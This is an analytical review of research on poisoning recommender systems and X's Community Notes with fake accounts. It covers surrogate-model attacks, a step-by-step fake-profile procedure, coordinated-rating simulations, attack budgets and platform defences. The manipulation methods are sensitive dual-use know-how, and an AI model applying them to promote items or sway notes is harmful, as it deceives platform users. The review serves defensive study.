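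When the attacker had all the ratings and the attack size was 3 percent, the attack put the target in the top ten recommendations for 41.7 percent of users on Amazon Digital Music and 54.3 percent on Yelp, compared with 0.17 and 0.15 percent without an attack. The experiment shows that the attack can still work when the attacker has only some of the ratings. At every share tested, it outperformed the better of two earlier attacks by Li and colleagues. However, Fang and colleagues plotted the results for smaller shares as curves without printing the values, so there is no exact figure for, say, an attacker with a tenth of the ratings.

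Access to the ratings may be only part of the reason these attacks succeeded and those of Aiolli and colleagues failed. The studies also differ greatly in the ratio of fake to real ratings, and an attacker needs no private data to give an obscure item hundreds of top ratings. In the Amazon Digital Music data, an item has about six ratings on average, and the attack adds 265 fake profiles (3 percent of the 8,844 users), each of which gives the target a top rating. On Yelp, the average is 20 ratings per item, and the attack adds 346 fake profiles. A randomly chosen target in these datasets therefore gets many times more fake ratings than real ones. Aiolli and colleagues used 302 fake profiles on MovieLens 1M, where films have an average of 271 real ratings, and they chose a target that was more popular than most.

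Knowing which users are influential seems to matter most to an attacker with few accounts, who is the more realistic kind. Fang and colleagues ran their attack with the 400 most influential users and again with 400 chosen at random. On Amazon Digital Music, at an attack size of 5 percent, the attack reached 60.2 percent of users with the influential set and 56.5 percent with the random one. At 0.3 percent, about 27 accounts, it reached 5.4 and 1.4 percent. Both versions used every rating, so this is only indirect evidence of how much access to the ratings matters.

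Huang and colleagues withheld 70 percent of the ratings from their attack on a neural network, and it lost little effectiveness. Like the results of Fang and colleagues, this shows that an optimised attack on data of this size does not need complete access to the ratings. But in all of these experiments, the attacker sees part of the same table that the recommender learns from. None tests the situation on Amazon, where the attacker can read reviews but the recommender also learns from purchases. Reviewers may differ from other customers, so an attacker who designs fake profiles around reviewers' tastes could be targeting the wrong people. How much this mismatch protects a platform is an open question, and probably matters more than the share of ratings an attacker can see.

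### Community Notes, where the ratings are public

On X, volunteers can attach short notes to posts that they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X displays a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The core of the system is a form of matrix factorization, adapted from recommenders, which Meta uses as well. It predicts the rating that contributor u gives to note n as

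μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings and i_u is how generous or harsh the contributor tends to be. The numbers f_u and f_n place the contributor and the note on a single scale, which typically corresponds to political orientation. The note's score, i_n, is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for the other terms. If only one political side likes a note, the product f_u × f_n explains most of its support and i_n stays low.

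A note needs a score above a threshold of about 0.40. Ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), and μ and i_u both average 0.17. For a note at the threshold, the model therefore predicts a rating of 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.40 = 0.74 from a typical contributor in the middle of the scale.

An attacker here doesn't need to crawl anything. The Community Notes code repository links to files with all notes, ratings and contributor data, which X publishes daily. X also publishes the algorithm so that anyone can audit it, and Mohammadi et al. (2026), who studied how the system works at scale, likewise describe both code and data as public. An independent project, Birdwatch Archive, set out to save each day's files, which would let an outsider study how the ratings changed over time. (Birdwatch was the system's original name.)

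X publishes the ratings of its notes after a 48-hour delay, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The paper used a release from January 2025, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. Anyone can run X's code on such a release to estimate the model's parameters, so the fully informed attacker whom Li and colleagues assumed in 2016 is realistic here, apart from the two-day delay.

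Selvam and colleagues asked how much such an attacker could do with a group of coordinated accounts. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the first author is a former intern on the team. They ran all their experiments in simulation, not on the live system.

In the attack, accounts first acquire rating histories that make them look like people with opposing views, then all support the same note. In the simulation, 100 accounts each rated 100 existing notes, and the retrained model placed them across the range from −0.4 to 0.4 on the scale of opinion. For each note less than two weeks old, Selvam and colleagues then calculated how many extra ratings from accounts in that range would lift it over the threshold.

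Fewer than ten ratings were enough to move 7.0 percent of notes with scores below the median. The paper's headline figure, "up to 10.7%", assumes accounts anywhere between −1 and 1, a range that real contributors cover but the simulated accounts did not reach. Notes just under the threshold were much easier to move than bad ones. Fewer than ten ratings were enough to move 27.2 percent of all notes below the threshold, 0.5 percent of those in the lowest quarter, and none of those the system already classed as not helpful.

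The calculation adds the most useful single rating at each step, so a better search might need fewer ratings. It also showed that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score, which would be hard to guess without the data. For each note, the model in effect plots contributors' ratings against their positions and fits a straight line through the points. The score is the height of the line at position zero. If all the existing ratings are high and come from contributors near −0.5, a low rating from someone at −1 tilts the line upward to the right, which raises it at zero.

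Ten ratings can have such an effect because the system gives each note one score for everybody, based mainly on the ratings of that note. A shop's recommender produces a different list for each customer, and getting an item onto many of those lists is a different task. The accounts are also more restricted than in the usual poisoning experiment, because they have to rate notes as the notes become available and can't be added to the matrix with a ready-made history. Selvam and colleagues call Community Notes unusually open to attackers and describe Netflix and Amazon as "comparatively more black-box". The simulation is therefore good evidence that an attacker can have complete access to a deployed system's ratings and benefit from it, but it can't be used to estimate the hit ratio of an attack on a shop's recommender.

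X's full system also has safeguards that the simulation left out. It checks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale. The accounts in the simulated attack would easily meet the last requirement, since they were built to occupy both sides. Real contributors can also undo an attack, because a note that appears publicly attracts more ratings and may then lose its status.

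The team responded to its findings with another check, which X has deployed. The system now calculates a second score from ratings that X has requested from contributors. If this score differs too much from the ordinary one, the note does not appear. Attackers can't count on X asking their accounts to rate the note they want to influence. The ratings remain public, but attackers have less control over where their accounts have influence.

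Other researchers have used the public ratings to look for defences in the model. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, analysed 45 million ratings by about 412,000 contributors from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The existing model gives every contributor equal influence on a note's score after accounting for political orientation. Goyal and colleagues add a number for each contributor that measures how closely their past ratings follow the quality of notes, as inferred from everyone's ratings. In the fitted model, the typical contributor keeps full influence, while the least reliable 1 percent have less than half that much.

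Goyal and colleagues then added simulated groups of coordinated raters to the real data. The attacked notes' scores moved substantially less than under the existing model. They claim protection only against naive attacks, such as accounts that always vote for one side or rate at random. Contributors' influence depends on their records, and an attacker who can read all the ratings might be able to build good records for fake accounts.

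Selvam and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Truong and colleagues (2025), who simulated different kinds of rater behaviour to estimate how often the system would publish unhelpful notes or miss helpful ones. All three groups simulated the manipulators, so their results concern what people could do with the published ratings. They don't establish that anyone has used the ratings for a coordinated campaign.

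## Whether an attacker needs to know the model

An attacker who has the ratings still has to predict how new ones will change the platform's recommendations. In laboratory tests, fake profiles designed to fool a guessed model usually keep much of their effect on a different model, although they sometimes work no better than profiles made by hand. These tests target single models, whereas large platforms generally run several in sequence.

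### What knowledge of the model buys

An attacker who has the ratings, the architecture and the training settings can use a close copy of the platform's model to calculate the effect of each fake rating. An attacker who uses a surrogate calculates the effect on a different model, and may choose fake ratings that have no effect on the platform's model.

The small matrix of Ana, Ben and Cara illustrates both outcomes. The fake profile that gave Thriller 1 a 5, Thriller 2 a 4 and Film Z a 5 raised Ben's predicted rating for Film Z from 2 to 3.5 under matrix factorization. Suppose the platform instead averages the Film Z ratings of everyone who has given some film the same rating as Ben. Ana and the fake profile both gave Thriller 1 a 5, as Ben did, so the prediction is the average of Ana's 2 and the fake profile's 5, which is again 3.5, and the attack transfers. But if the platform copies the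 one user who agrees with Ben most often, it copies Ana, who matches him on two films, and the prediction stays at 2.

Part of an attack's effect hardly depends on the model. Huang and colleagues added fake profiles equal to 5 percent of users to MovieLens 100K. Profiles with randomly chosen fillers raised the target's hit ratio from 0.25 to 0.78 percent, and optimised ones raised it to 1.51 percent. They then dropped the rule that every fake account must interact with the target. The random profiles stopped working, and the optimised ones reached only 0.64 percent. Most of the effect therefore came from the added interactions with the target, which can influence any recommender that learns from interactions.

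### An attack designed on a surrogate

The victim in these experiments was neural matrix factorization. This model multiplies one pair of user and item vectors in the ordinary way, passes a second pair through several layers of a neural network, and combines the results into a score. The attack builds one fake profile at a time:

1. Create a fake account that has interacted only with the target, and add it to the data.
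2. Train the surrogate normally on the enlarged data, so that it makes sensible recommendations.
3. Continue training with an added penalty for every real user whose top ten does not include the target. The penalty depends on the gap between the target's score and the lowest score on the list.
4. Use the surrogate to predict which items the fake account would like, and choose the 30 highest-scoring ones as fillers. The attack lowers the scores of items that earlier fake accounts have used, to link the target with a wider range of items.
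5. Add the finished profile to the data and start on the next one.

The penalty in step 3 applies until the target clears the threshold for the list by a set margin. Huang and colleagues included this margin partly to improve transfer. A target that only just makes the list on the surrogate could easily miss it on the victim.

In the main experiment, the attacker knew the victim model's architecture and settings. To test what happens when the attacker guesses wrong, the researchers kept the same fake profiles and changed the number of neural-network layers in the victim model. The table gives the percentage of real users whose top ten recommendations included the target item. "Older" is the best of three earlier attacks: random, bandwagon and an optimised attack on matrix factorization by Li and colleagues.

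| Data and targets | Attack size | Known: no attack | Known: older | Known: new | Guessed: no attack | Guessed: older | Guessed: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K, random | 1% | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| MovieLens 100K, random | 5% | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.51 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| MovieLens 100K, unpopular | 1% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| MovieLens 100K, unpopular | 5% | 0 | 0.33 | 2.06 | 0 | 0.35 | 1.41 |
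| Last.fm, random | 1% | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Last.fm, random | 5% | 0.24 | 2.16 | 2.43 | 0.09 | 1.89 | 2.14 |
| Last.fm, unpopular | 1% | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Last.fm, unpopular | 5% | 0.03 | 1.18 | 1.61 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.84 |

On MovieLens, the wrong guess about the model made little difference for random targets and reduced the effect for unpopular ones by about a third at the larger attack size. All three older attacks did better than the new one for random targets on Last.fm at an attack size of 1 percent. Huang and colleagues report that their attack increased the hit ratio for random Last.fm targets by about 22.8 times, but it reached only about 15 of the 701 users.

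This is a mild test of an attacker who doesn't know the model, since the attacker is wrong only about the number of layers. The test also doesn't include profiles designed for the second victim and tested on it, which would show how much knowing the model helps. Without that comparison, some of the differences in the table may arise because one victim is easier to attack.

### Transfer between different kinds of model

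Yang and colleagues tested their attack on models that differ more from the surrogate. Their system, RAGAN, starts from real users' profiles and trains a network to produce similar ratings. A commercial language model then writes a review for each rating, using real reviews of similar products as examples. The surrogate, DeepCoNN++, predicts preferences from review text, and RAGAN uses its feedback to improve the fake profiles. The attacker also trains a detector that penalises profiles that look unlike real ones.

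The researchers tested the attack on four models that the attacker knew nothing about: weighted matrix factorization; neural collaborative filtering, a family that includes the model Huang and colleagues attacked; LightGCN, which passes information along a graph of users and items; and DeepCoNN, which uses the text of reviews. They also tested it on DeepCoNN++ itself, which is equivalent to the attacker knowing the model.

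All these tests used small datasets from Amazon and Yelp. The Amazon Musical Instruments data have 1,429 users and 900 items, and the Yelp sample has 1,599 users and 1,318 items. The default attack size of 3 percent is 43 fake profiles for Musical Instruments and 48 for Yelp. In each cell below, the first number is the hit ratio in percent for Musical Instruments and the second is for Yelp.

| Victim | Random attack | RAGAN without surrogate feedback | RAGAN, half the data | RAGAN, all the data |
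|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted matrix factorization | 26.5 / 9.4 | 46.7 / 12.8 | 57.8 / 23.8 | 63.1 / 24.9 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 15.0 / 7.8 | 26.1 / 12.5 | 39.0 / 18.7 | 42.1 / 20.4 |
| LightGCN | 6.0 / 1.4 | 14.1 / 6.5 | 22.0 / 11.6 | 25.7 / 13.1 |
| DeepCoNN | not reported | 30.2 / 8.5 | 52.1 / 23.8 | 56.2 / 26.0 |
| DeepCoNN++ (the surrogate) | not reported | 43.7 / 15.9 | 71.6 / 42.7 | 74.4 / 45.0 |

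The paper presents RAGAN as an attack for people with limited data, but its main results are for an attacker who has every rating and review. Withholding half of the records made the attack less effective by 3 to 5 percentage points on Musical Instruments and 1 to 2 on Yelp. These losses are small, but half of a platform's records is still far more than most outsiders could collect.

Feedback from the surrogate improved the attack on every victim model, and on Yelp it tripled the hit ratio against DeepCoNN. The comparison may exaggerate the surrogate's contribution, because switching off its feedback also left the system with only the goal of making fake profiles look ordinary. Even so, a surrogate that uses review text helped against three victims that use only ratings. Better text must have helped those attacks indirectly, by changing the feedback that shaped the fake ratings.

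Attacks designed for one family of models can lose much of their advantage on another. Yang and colleagues ran the optimised attack that Li and colleagues had designed for matrix factorization. On the Musical Instruments dataset, it beat the random attack by about 13 percentage points against a matrix factorization model, but by only 1 point against neural collaborative filtering and 3 points against LightGCN.

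However, differences between experiments can matter more than the attacker's knowledge. The attack by Huang and colleagues, another of the baselines, reached 25.3 percent of users on Musical Instruments and 11.6 percent on Yelp against neural collaborative filtering, at an attack size of 3 percent. In its designers' tests of random targets at the same attack size, it reached 1.0 percent on MovieLens 100K and 1.4 percent on Last.fm. An item in the Musical Instruments data has about 11 ratings on average, and the attack adds 43. A high hit ratio against an unknown model may therefore mean only that the dataset is easy to poison.

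### Learning from the recommendations themselves

An attacker may also have neither the ratings nor the model. *Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that relies only on what a site shows its users. On a site that lists similar products on each product's page, a program opens one item, records the recommendations, moves on to one of them and repeats. Where recommendations depend on a user's history, the attacker can rate random items from several accounts and record what the site suggests.

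The surrogate represents each item as a vector of 128 numbers. Training moves the vectors until items that the site recommends together are close to each other, with the top recommendations closest. The attacker then calculates how the vectors would have to move to make the target a near neighbour of many other items. Next, the attacker estimates how often pairs of items would have to appear together in users' histories to cause that movement, and uses fake accounts to add the missing pairs.

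Zhang and colleagues collected recommendations from four live sites and compared the surrogate's ten nearest neighbours for each test item with the site's ten recommendations. They had collected about a quarter of Airbnb's Manhattan listings, and 97.4 percent of the recommendations matched. For Amazon, they had collected 50,000 of more than 350 million items, and 73.8 percent matched. They picked the test items from the data they had collected and describe no separate test set, so these figures may largely measure how well the surrogate fits recommendations it was trained on.

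Matching a site's current recommendations is also easier than predicting how it will respond to an attack. Two sites could show identical lists even if one ignores ratings from new accounts and the other counts them in full. A surrogate trained on those lists would be the same for both sites, but an attack from new accounts would work only on the site that counts their ratings.

For ethical reasons, the researchers tested the attacks only on offline datasets. They measured the share of top-ten places that went to several target items at once, so their percentages can't be compared directly with those of Huang and colleagues. On MovieLens 100K and Amazon's Digital Music data, they compared their attack with two older methods by Li and colleagues, which had access to all the ratings and the algorithm. The better of the two older methods always beat the new attack at attack sizes of 1 and 5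 percent, although the researchers claim in their introduction that the new attack outperforms such fully informed methods.

At 5 percent, its score was 6 to 33 percent higher, depending on the dataset and the victim. At 1 percent, it was 18 to 118 percent higher. An attacker with many accounts therefore lost little by working from recommendations alone, while one with fewer accounts could lose more than half the effect. The older methods also had access to the ratings, so knowing the model explains only part of this difference.

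Results against neural networks depended even more on the number of accounts. On MovieLens 1M, the attack won 19 to 30 percent of the places at an attack size of 5 percent, compared with 4 to 11 percent for random profiles. At 1 percent, or about 60 accounts, it won only 1 to 2 percent, barely better than random profiles.

An attacker can also limit the work to one small category. Zhang and colleagues trained a surrogate model on recommendations for 40 crime documentaries, then added 100 fake accounts to the full MovieLens 20M data. The targets took 39.7 percent of the places in the recommendations. But the fake accounts equaled about 12 percent of the category's 858 users, so the attack was large relative to its audience.

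### What production systems add

In all three papers, the attacked system is a single model whose ranking becomes the final list. Large platforms have usually split recommendation into stages. Covington, Adams and Sargin, engineers at Google, described YouTube's recommender in 2016 as two neural networks in sequence. The first narrows millions of videos to a few hundred candidates, and the second ranks these using hundreds of features, including the user's past contact with the channel. The engineers also took a fixed number of training examples from each user so that very active people would not dominate, which means a fake account gains little from a very long history.

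Twitter, as X was then called, described a longer sequence in 2023. For each request, it gathered about 1,500 posts, scored them with a neural network, and applied filters and rules, such as removing posts from blocked accounts and avoiding long runs of posts by one author. Some companies have begun to merge the stages. In 2025, engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, presented OneRec, a single model that generates recommendations without separate retrieval and ranking.

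Separate retrieval and ranking stages can help or hinder an attacker. It is easier to get an item into a list of 500 candidates than into a top ten, but the item's final rank may then depend on information the fake accounts don't control, such as how long real people watch it. In a hypothetical attack, the target becomes a candidate for 30 percent of users and the ranker puts it in the top ten for one in twenty of those users, so the final hit ratio is 1.5 percent. An experiment that poisons only the retrieval model and treats its ten best candidates as the final list can't predict how often the ranker would put the target in the top ten.

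Zhang and colleagues added genres to a neural recommender, which made it slightly closer to a production ranker. At an attack size of 5 percent on MovieLens 1M, the share of places won fell from 22.4 to 20.3 percent with genres added. This suggests genres offer little protection, but a film's genre is fixed and doesn't reflect how viewers respond to it. None of the three papers tests an attack on a system with separate retrieval, ranking and filtering stages.

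Huang and colleagues filtered out suspected fake profiles before training, which removed much of the benefit of knowing the model. With the filter, at an attack size of 1 percent on MovieLens 100K, their attack and all three older ones each reached 0.29 percent of users, compared with 0.25 percent without an attack. At an attack size of 5 percent, theirs still reached 0.67 percent, while the best older one reached 0.31 percent. The filter also deleted about 13 percent of genuine users, which would be a serious drawback for a real platform.

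### Published code and disclosure rules

Some platforms reveal part of the model themselves. In March 2023, Twitter published much of the code behind its main feed, including the stages described above. The documentation gave the weights the ranker used to combine the predicted probabilities of a user's reactions to a post, such as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Twitter withheld the training data, the trained models' parameters, and code that it thought would help people get around its protections against abuse. In January 2026, X published code for a newer version in which a transformer, the type of network used in language models, does most of the ranking.

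Anyone studying that feed can therefore know the form of the model, as Li and colleagues assumed. But without the training data or trained parameters, an outsider can't reproduce the model's predictions for real users or calculate exactly how a fake interaction would change them. The attacker would have to train the published architecture on other data, so the resulting model would again be a surrogate. For Community Notes, by contrast, X also publishes the ratings. Published code can also fall out of date as the company changes its system.

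European Union law requires much less than publishing the code. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, online platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. A 2019 regulation on platforms' dealings with businesses has a similar rule for rankings, but does not require platforms to disclose their algorithms or any information that would, with reasonable certainty, enable someone to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. A seller might learn from these disclosures that past purchases count for more than price, but would know less about the model than the attacker who was wrong only about its number of layers.

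## What one to five percent of users means

An attacker who knows the ratings and can imitate the model still needs enough fake accounts. Expressing their number as a percentage of real users makes it easy to compare attacks on datasets of different sizes, but it is a poor guide to how many accounts an attacker needs on a real platform. To promote a single item, the attacker mainly has to outweigh the real users of that item and similar ones, and there may be few such users even on a very large site.

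### From percentages to accounts

The table converts the usual percentages into numbers of accounts, using user and rating counts from Aiolli and colleagues. The figures in the last column apply if every fake profile rates the target and the target starts with an average number of ratings.

| Data | Real users | Fakes at 1% | Fakes at 5% | Real ratings per item, on average | Fake share of the target's ratings at 1% |
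|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 943 | 9 | 47 | 61 | 13% |
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 60 | 302 | 271 | 18% |
| MovieLens 20M | 138,493 | 1,385 | 6,925 | 764 | 64% |
| Netflix Prize | 480,188 | 4,802 | 24,009 | 5,654 | 46% |
| A platform with a billion users | 1,000,000,000 | 10 million | 50 million | – | – |

One person could run nine accounts by hand, but ten million would be more than the population of many countries. Aiolli and colleagues call 1 to 15 percent a reasonable range, but add that an affordable attack on today's services would be far below 1 percent. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), which presents a software library for testing recommenders, uses 20 percent, or about 1,200 fake accounts on MovieLens 1M. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) tests attacks of 1 to 9 percent.

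Some studies choose the number of fake profiles to suit the experiment. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) justifies its attack size as "roughly the population which can manifest the differences among attack models". This is sensible for comparing attacks, since they might all score zero with too few fake profiles, but it isn't based on how many accounts an attacker could get.

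### Which total to divide by

The same attack can look small or large depending on whether it is measured as a share of users, of all ratings, or of the target's ratings. Suppose an attacker adds 60 profiles to MovieLens 1M, each rating 30 filler films and the target film. The profiles make up 1 percent of users but contribute only 1,860 ratings, or 0.2 percent of the dataset's million. If the target is an average film, they supply 18 percent of its ratings. If it had only ten ratings before the attack, they supply 86 percent.

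The share of all data is the right measure for some purposes. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved a limit on how far manipulators can distort a recommender's predictions on average:

distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r))

Here r is the manipulators' share of the data (in the formal model, their share of accounts) and n is the number of products already rated by the user receiving recommendations. Distortion measures how far manipulation moves the predicted probabilities from those based on honest data alone. If users only say whether they like a product, the loss in correct predictions is at most the square root of half the distortion. With r at 10 percent and n at 21, the distortion is at most 0.005, so a system that was right 80 percent of the time would still be right at least 75 percent of the time. With r at 1 percent and the same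 n, the loss would be at most 1.5 percentage points.

The limit holds whatever the manipulators do, even if they know all the honest data. It applies to what Yan and Van Roy call linear algorithms, whose predictions are a weighted average of those they would make from the honest data alone and from the manipulated data alone. As a user rates more products, the ratings show which data predict that user better, so the manipulated data lose weight.

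But this is an average over all products, and Yan and Van Roy say it doesn't guarantee the safety of any particular product. A seller who wants to promote one product doesn't care if the other predictions stay accurate. The limit also doesn't hold for nearest-neighbour methods, because fake profiles that predict a user badly can remain among the user's neighbours while honest ones drop out. When Yan and Van Roy added fake ratings to Netflix data, the distortion of a nearest-neighbour algorithm far exceeded the limit, while two algorithms of the kinds they recommend stayed below it.

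Three studies found that longer fake profiles do not always work better, so the fake share of all interactions does not by itself determine whether a promotion succeeds. According to *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019), fake users with more ratings than the average real user are less similar to real users, which weakens the attack. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* also reports that too many interactions per profile can reduce the effect. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026), which studies attacks meant to make recommendations less fair, found the strongest effect on Last.fm data at 300 interactions per profile, close to the real average. The attack in that experiment worked best with 20 fake profiles, a medium number in the range tested, so adding accounts did not always help either.

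For a promotion attack, the number of fake ratings per real rating of the target is more informative than the percentage of users. If p is the attack size as a share of users and d is the share of the rating matrix that is filled, a target with an average number of ratings receives p/d fake ratings for each real one, regardless of the number of users. On MovieLens 1M, where 4.49 percent of the matrix is filled, a 1 percent attack adds about one fake rating for every five real ones. In some Amazon data, where only 0.04 percent is filled, a 1 percent attack adds 25 fake ratings for every real one.

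This helps explain why attacks measured in percentages do better on sparse data. At an attack size of 2 percent, the attack in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* had a hit ratio of 17.9 percent on Amazon data and 9.1 percent on the denser MovieLens data. Fang and colleagues noticed the same pattern in 2018 but wrote that it arises because fake users can more easily resemble many real users when the data are sparse. Both explanations may be right.

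### An example with item-to-item similarity

Many shops show a list of related products beside each item. One way to build this list is to score each pair of items by the number of people who bought both, divided by the square root of the product of the two items' buyer counts. This score is the cosine similarity of the two items' columns in a table that has a row for each user, with a one if the user bought the item and a zero if not.

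Suppose a real users have bought the target and b have bought another item, the anchor, beside which the attacker wants the target to appear. Of these users, c have bought both. The attacker adds m fake profiles that contain both items, so the similarity becomes

(c + m) / √((a + m)(b + m))

The total number of users does not appear in the formula. With a = 10 and c = 0, the result depends heavily on the anchor's popularity:

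| Real buyers of the anchor (b) | Similarity with 50 fake profiles | Fake profiles needed for a similarity of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 | about 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | about 430 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | about 4,200 |

Fifty accounts could therefore link an obscure product to a moderately popular one on a site of any size, provided the site has such an item, but the audience would be limited. A thousand buyers are 0.1 percent of a million users and 0.0001 percent of a billion. The attacker reaches the same number of people in both cases, but the hit ratio over all users is a thousand times lower on the larger site.

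A similarity of 0.20 also doesn't guarantee the target a place on the list, because the anchor's other neighbours may have higher similarities. Another product with 1,000 buyers, 250 of whom also bought the anchor, has a similarity of 0.25. If ten products have similarities at least that high, a list of ten will not include the target.

Large shops grow in two ways, and only one of them forces an attacker to use more fake profiles. If every real count doubles, the rivals' similarities stay the same, but the target's falls from 0.20 to 0.13, and the attacker needs 100 fake profiles instead of 50. If the platform instead adds new products with their own small audiences, the attacker can still find an anchor with 1,000 buyers.

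Other models respond differently to platform size. In a recommender that relies on each user's 40 most similar users, fake profiles face more competition for those 40 places as more people with similar tastes join. Weighted matrix factorization treats every missing interaction as weak evidence that a user isn't interested. Each real user who has never interacted with the target item therefore lowers its score slightly, and larger platforms have more of these users.

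### IndirectAD and budgets below one percent

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar link between two items to promote one of them while controlling far less than 1 percent of accounts. The paper calls the other item a trigger, by analogy with attacks that train a model to misbehave when its input contains a hidden pattern.

The attacker trains a surrogate model on part of the data, uses it to estimate how easily each item could be promoted to the audience, and picks the easiest as the trigger. The fake profiles contain both the trigger and the target, and the attacker adjusts their other interactions to promote the two items equally. Since the recommender learns that the same people like both items, the trigger's appeal to the audience helps promote the target. A simpler way of choosing the trigger, which compares how the audience and other users ranked each item, was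 about half as effective on the Amazon Books data but still beat the older attack used for comparison.

The surrogate was a weighted matrix factorization model. The victims were another model of this type and two neural networks, ItemAE and Mult-VAE. The table shows the percentage of evaluated users with the target in their top 20 for the weighted matrix factorization victim. For each dataset, the first row is for a nominal budget of 0.1 percent and the second is for 0.05 percent. The older attack is the one Tang and colleagues published in 2020.

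| Dataset | Real users | Fake accounts | No attack | Tang and colleagues | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books | 21,965 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.14 |
| Amazon Books | 21,965 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Amazon Arts | 19,008 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Amazon Arts | 19,008 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Steam (games) | 31,971 | 15 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Steam (games) | 31,971 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
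| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 3 | 5.36 | 5.57 | 6.51 |
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 1 | 5.82 | 5.36 | 6.20 |

Mao and colleagues calculated the percentages of fake accounts from the half of the users whose data the attacker could use, so their share of all users is even smaller. On Amazon Books, ten fake accounts are 0.046 percent of all users. But they add ten interactions to the target book, more than the eight or so that a book in this dataset has on average.

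The successes also involve very few people. In the main Books experiment, the audience was one of ten groups of users with similar histories. All the results for that group are multiples of 1/1,050, which would fit seven target items tested on about 150 users each. If so, the 1.14 percent is 12 hits in total, or fewer than two users per target, and the 0.38 percent is four hits.

Mao and colleagues also tried a larger audience, a third of users chosen at random. With ten fake accounts, the hit ratio on weighted matrix factorization fell to 0.40 percent, but the attack probably reached more people. The results are consistent with seven targets and an audience of 3,661 users. That would mean 103 hits, or about 15 real users per target, about five more than the number of fake accounts.

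On MovieLens 1M, the measured effect of a single fake account is too small to trust. The hit ratio rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, depending on the victim. But the hit ratio without any attack, which should not depend on the attacker's budget, differs by 0.2 to 0.6 points between the two budgets. Random variation in training or in the choice of users could explain the whole gain.

*IndirectAD*'s advantage over the older attack is also less clear than it looks from the zeros. In a later detection test, again on Books with randomly chosen users, the attack by Tang and colleagues reached 0.31 percent of users with ten accounts and 0.15 percent with five, while *IndirectAD* reached 0.74 and 0.19 percent. *IndirectAD* was clearly better with ten accounts, but with five the difference was smaller than the variation the researchers report between runs.

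Mao and colleagues tried to simulate an attacker with an old public dataset by designing the fake profiles with data from half of the users, then training the victim model on data from all of them. The attack still worked, but this mainly shows that the profiles can influence a model trained on additional people from the same dataset. It doesn't show whether the attack would work after tastes and products have changed. They also give no results for an attacker who designs profiles using all the data, so it's unclear how much the missing half matters.

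They tested two detection methods, scoring each by how often it would rate a random fake profile as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. A published detector scored at most 0.22, so it usually ranked real users as more suspicious. Reversing its ranking would give a score of at least 0.78, but a defender would have to know already which profiles were fake to tell that it needed reversing. A simple check for unusual pairs of items scored 0.72 against the standard version of the attack with ten accounts. Linking the two items less consistently made the profiles harder to detect in some tests but generally weakened the ten-account attack.

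Mao and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence about large commercial platforms. They point out that registering accounts still has a cost even when the budget is small, and that platforms also look for bots, unnatural timing and networks of linked accounts. An attacker with data from an unrelated site might do worse than one with part of the platform's own data.

Their experiments show that a handful of profiles can change some recommendations when the target has few interactions, but not that 0.05 percent is enough in general. On a platform with a billion users, 0.05 percent is 500,000 accounts, while the experiments used between one and fifteen. The results don't indicate whether fifteen accounts would be enough on a larger site or whether an attacker there would need thousands.

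### Whether the number grows with the platform

To settle this, a researcher could take samples of different sizes from one large dataset, add the same 50 fake profiles to each, and count how many people receive the target as a recommendation. They would also have to separate the effect of having more users from the effect of having more products. None of the studies discussed so far did this.

Deldjoo, Di Noia and colleagues (2020) come closest in *How Dataset Characteristics Affect the Robustness of Collaborative Recommendation Models*. They drew 600 samples from each of three datasets (MovieLens 20M, Yelp and Last.fm), each sample with 100 to 2,500 users and 100 to 2,500 items. They ran six hand-made attacks on three recommenders and used regression to estimate how the shape, size and density of the matrix affected how much the attacks raised the hit ratio. The doctoral thesis *Adversarial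 Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* gives a fuller account and reports a total of 97,200 simulated attacks. The main analysis covers only an attack size of 1 percent, because larger attacks worked in every condition.

With random fillers and all three datasets combined, a matrix with ten times as many cells reduced the rise in the hit ratio by about 0.20 for a recommender based on similar users and by about 0.10 for one based on similar items. The researchers suggest that these neighbourhood methods benefit from having more genuine users and items to compare. For matrix factorization, the larger matrix increased the rise by about 0.05, but the effect varied by dataset, with larger matrices making the attack stronger on Yelp samples and weaker on Last.fm samples. All three estimates hold density and the ratio of users to items constant.

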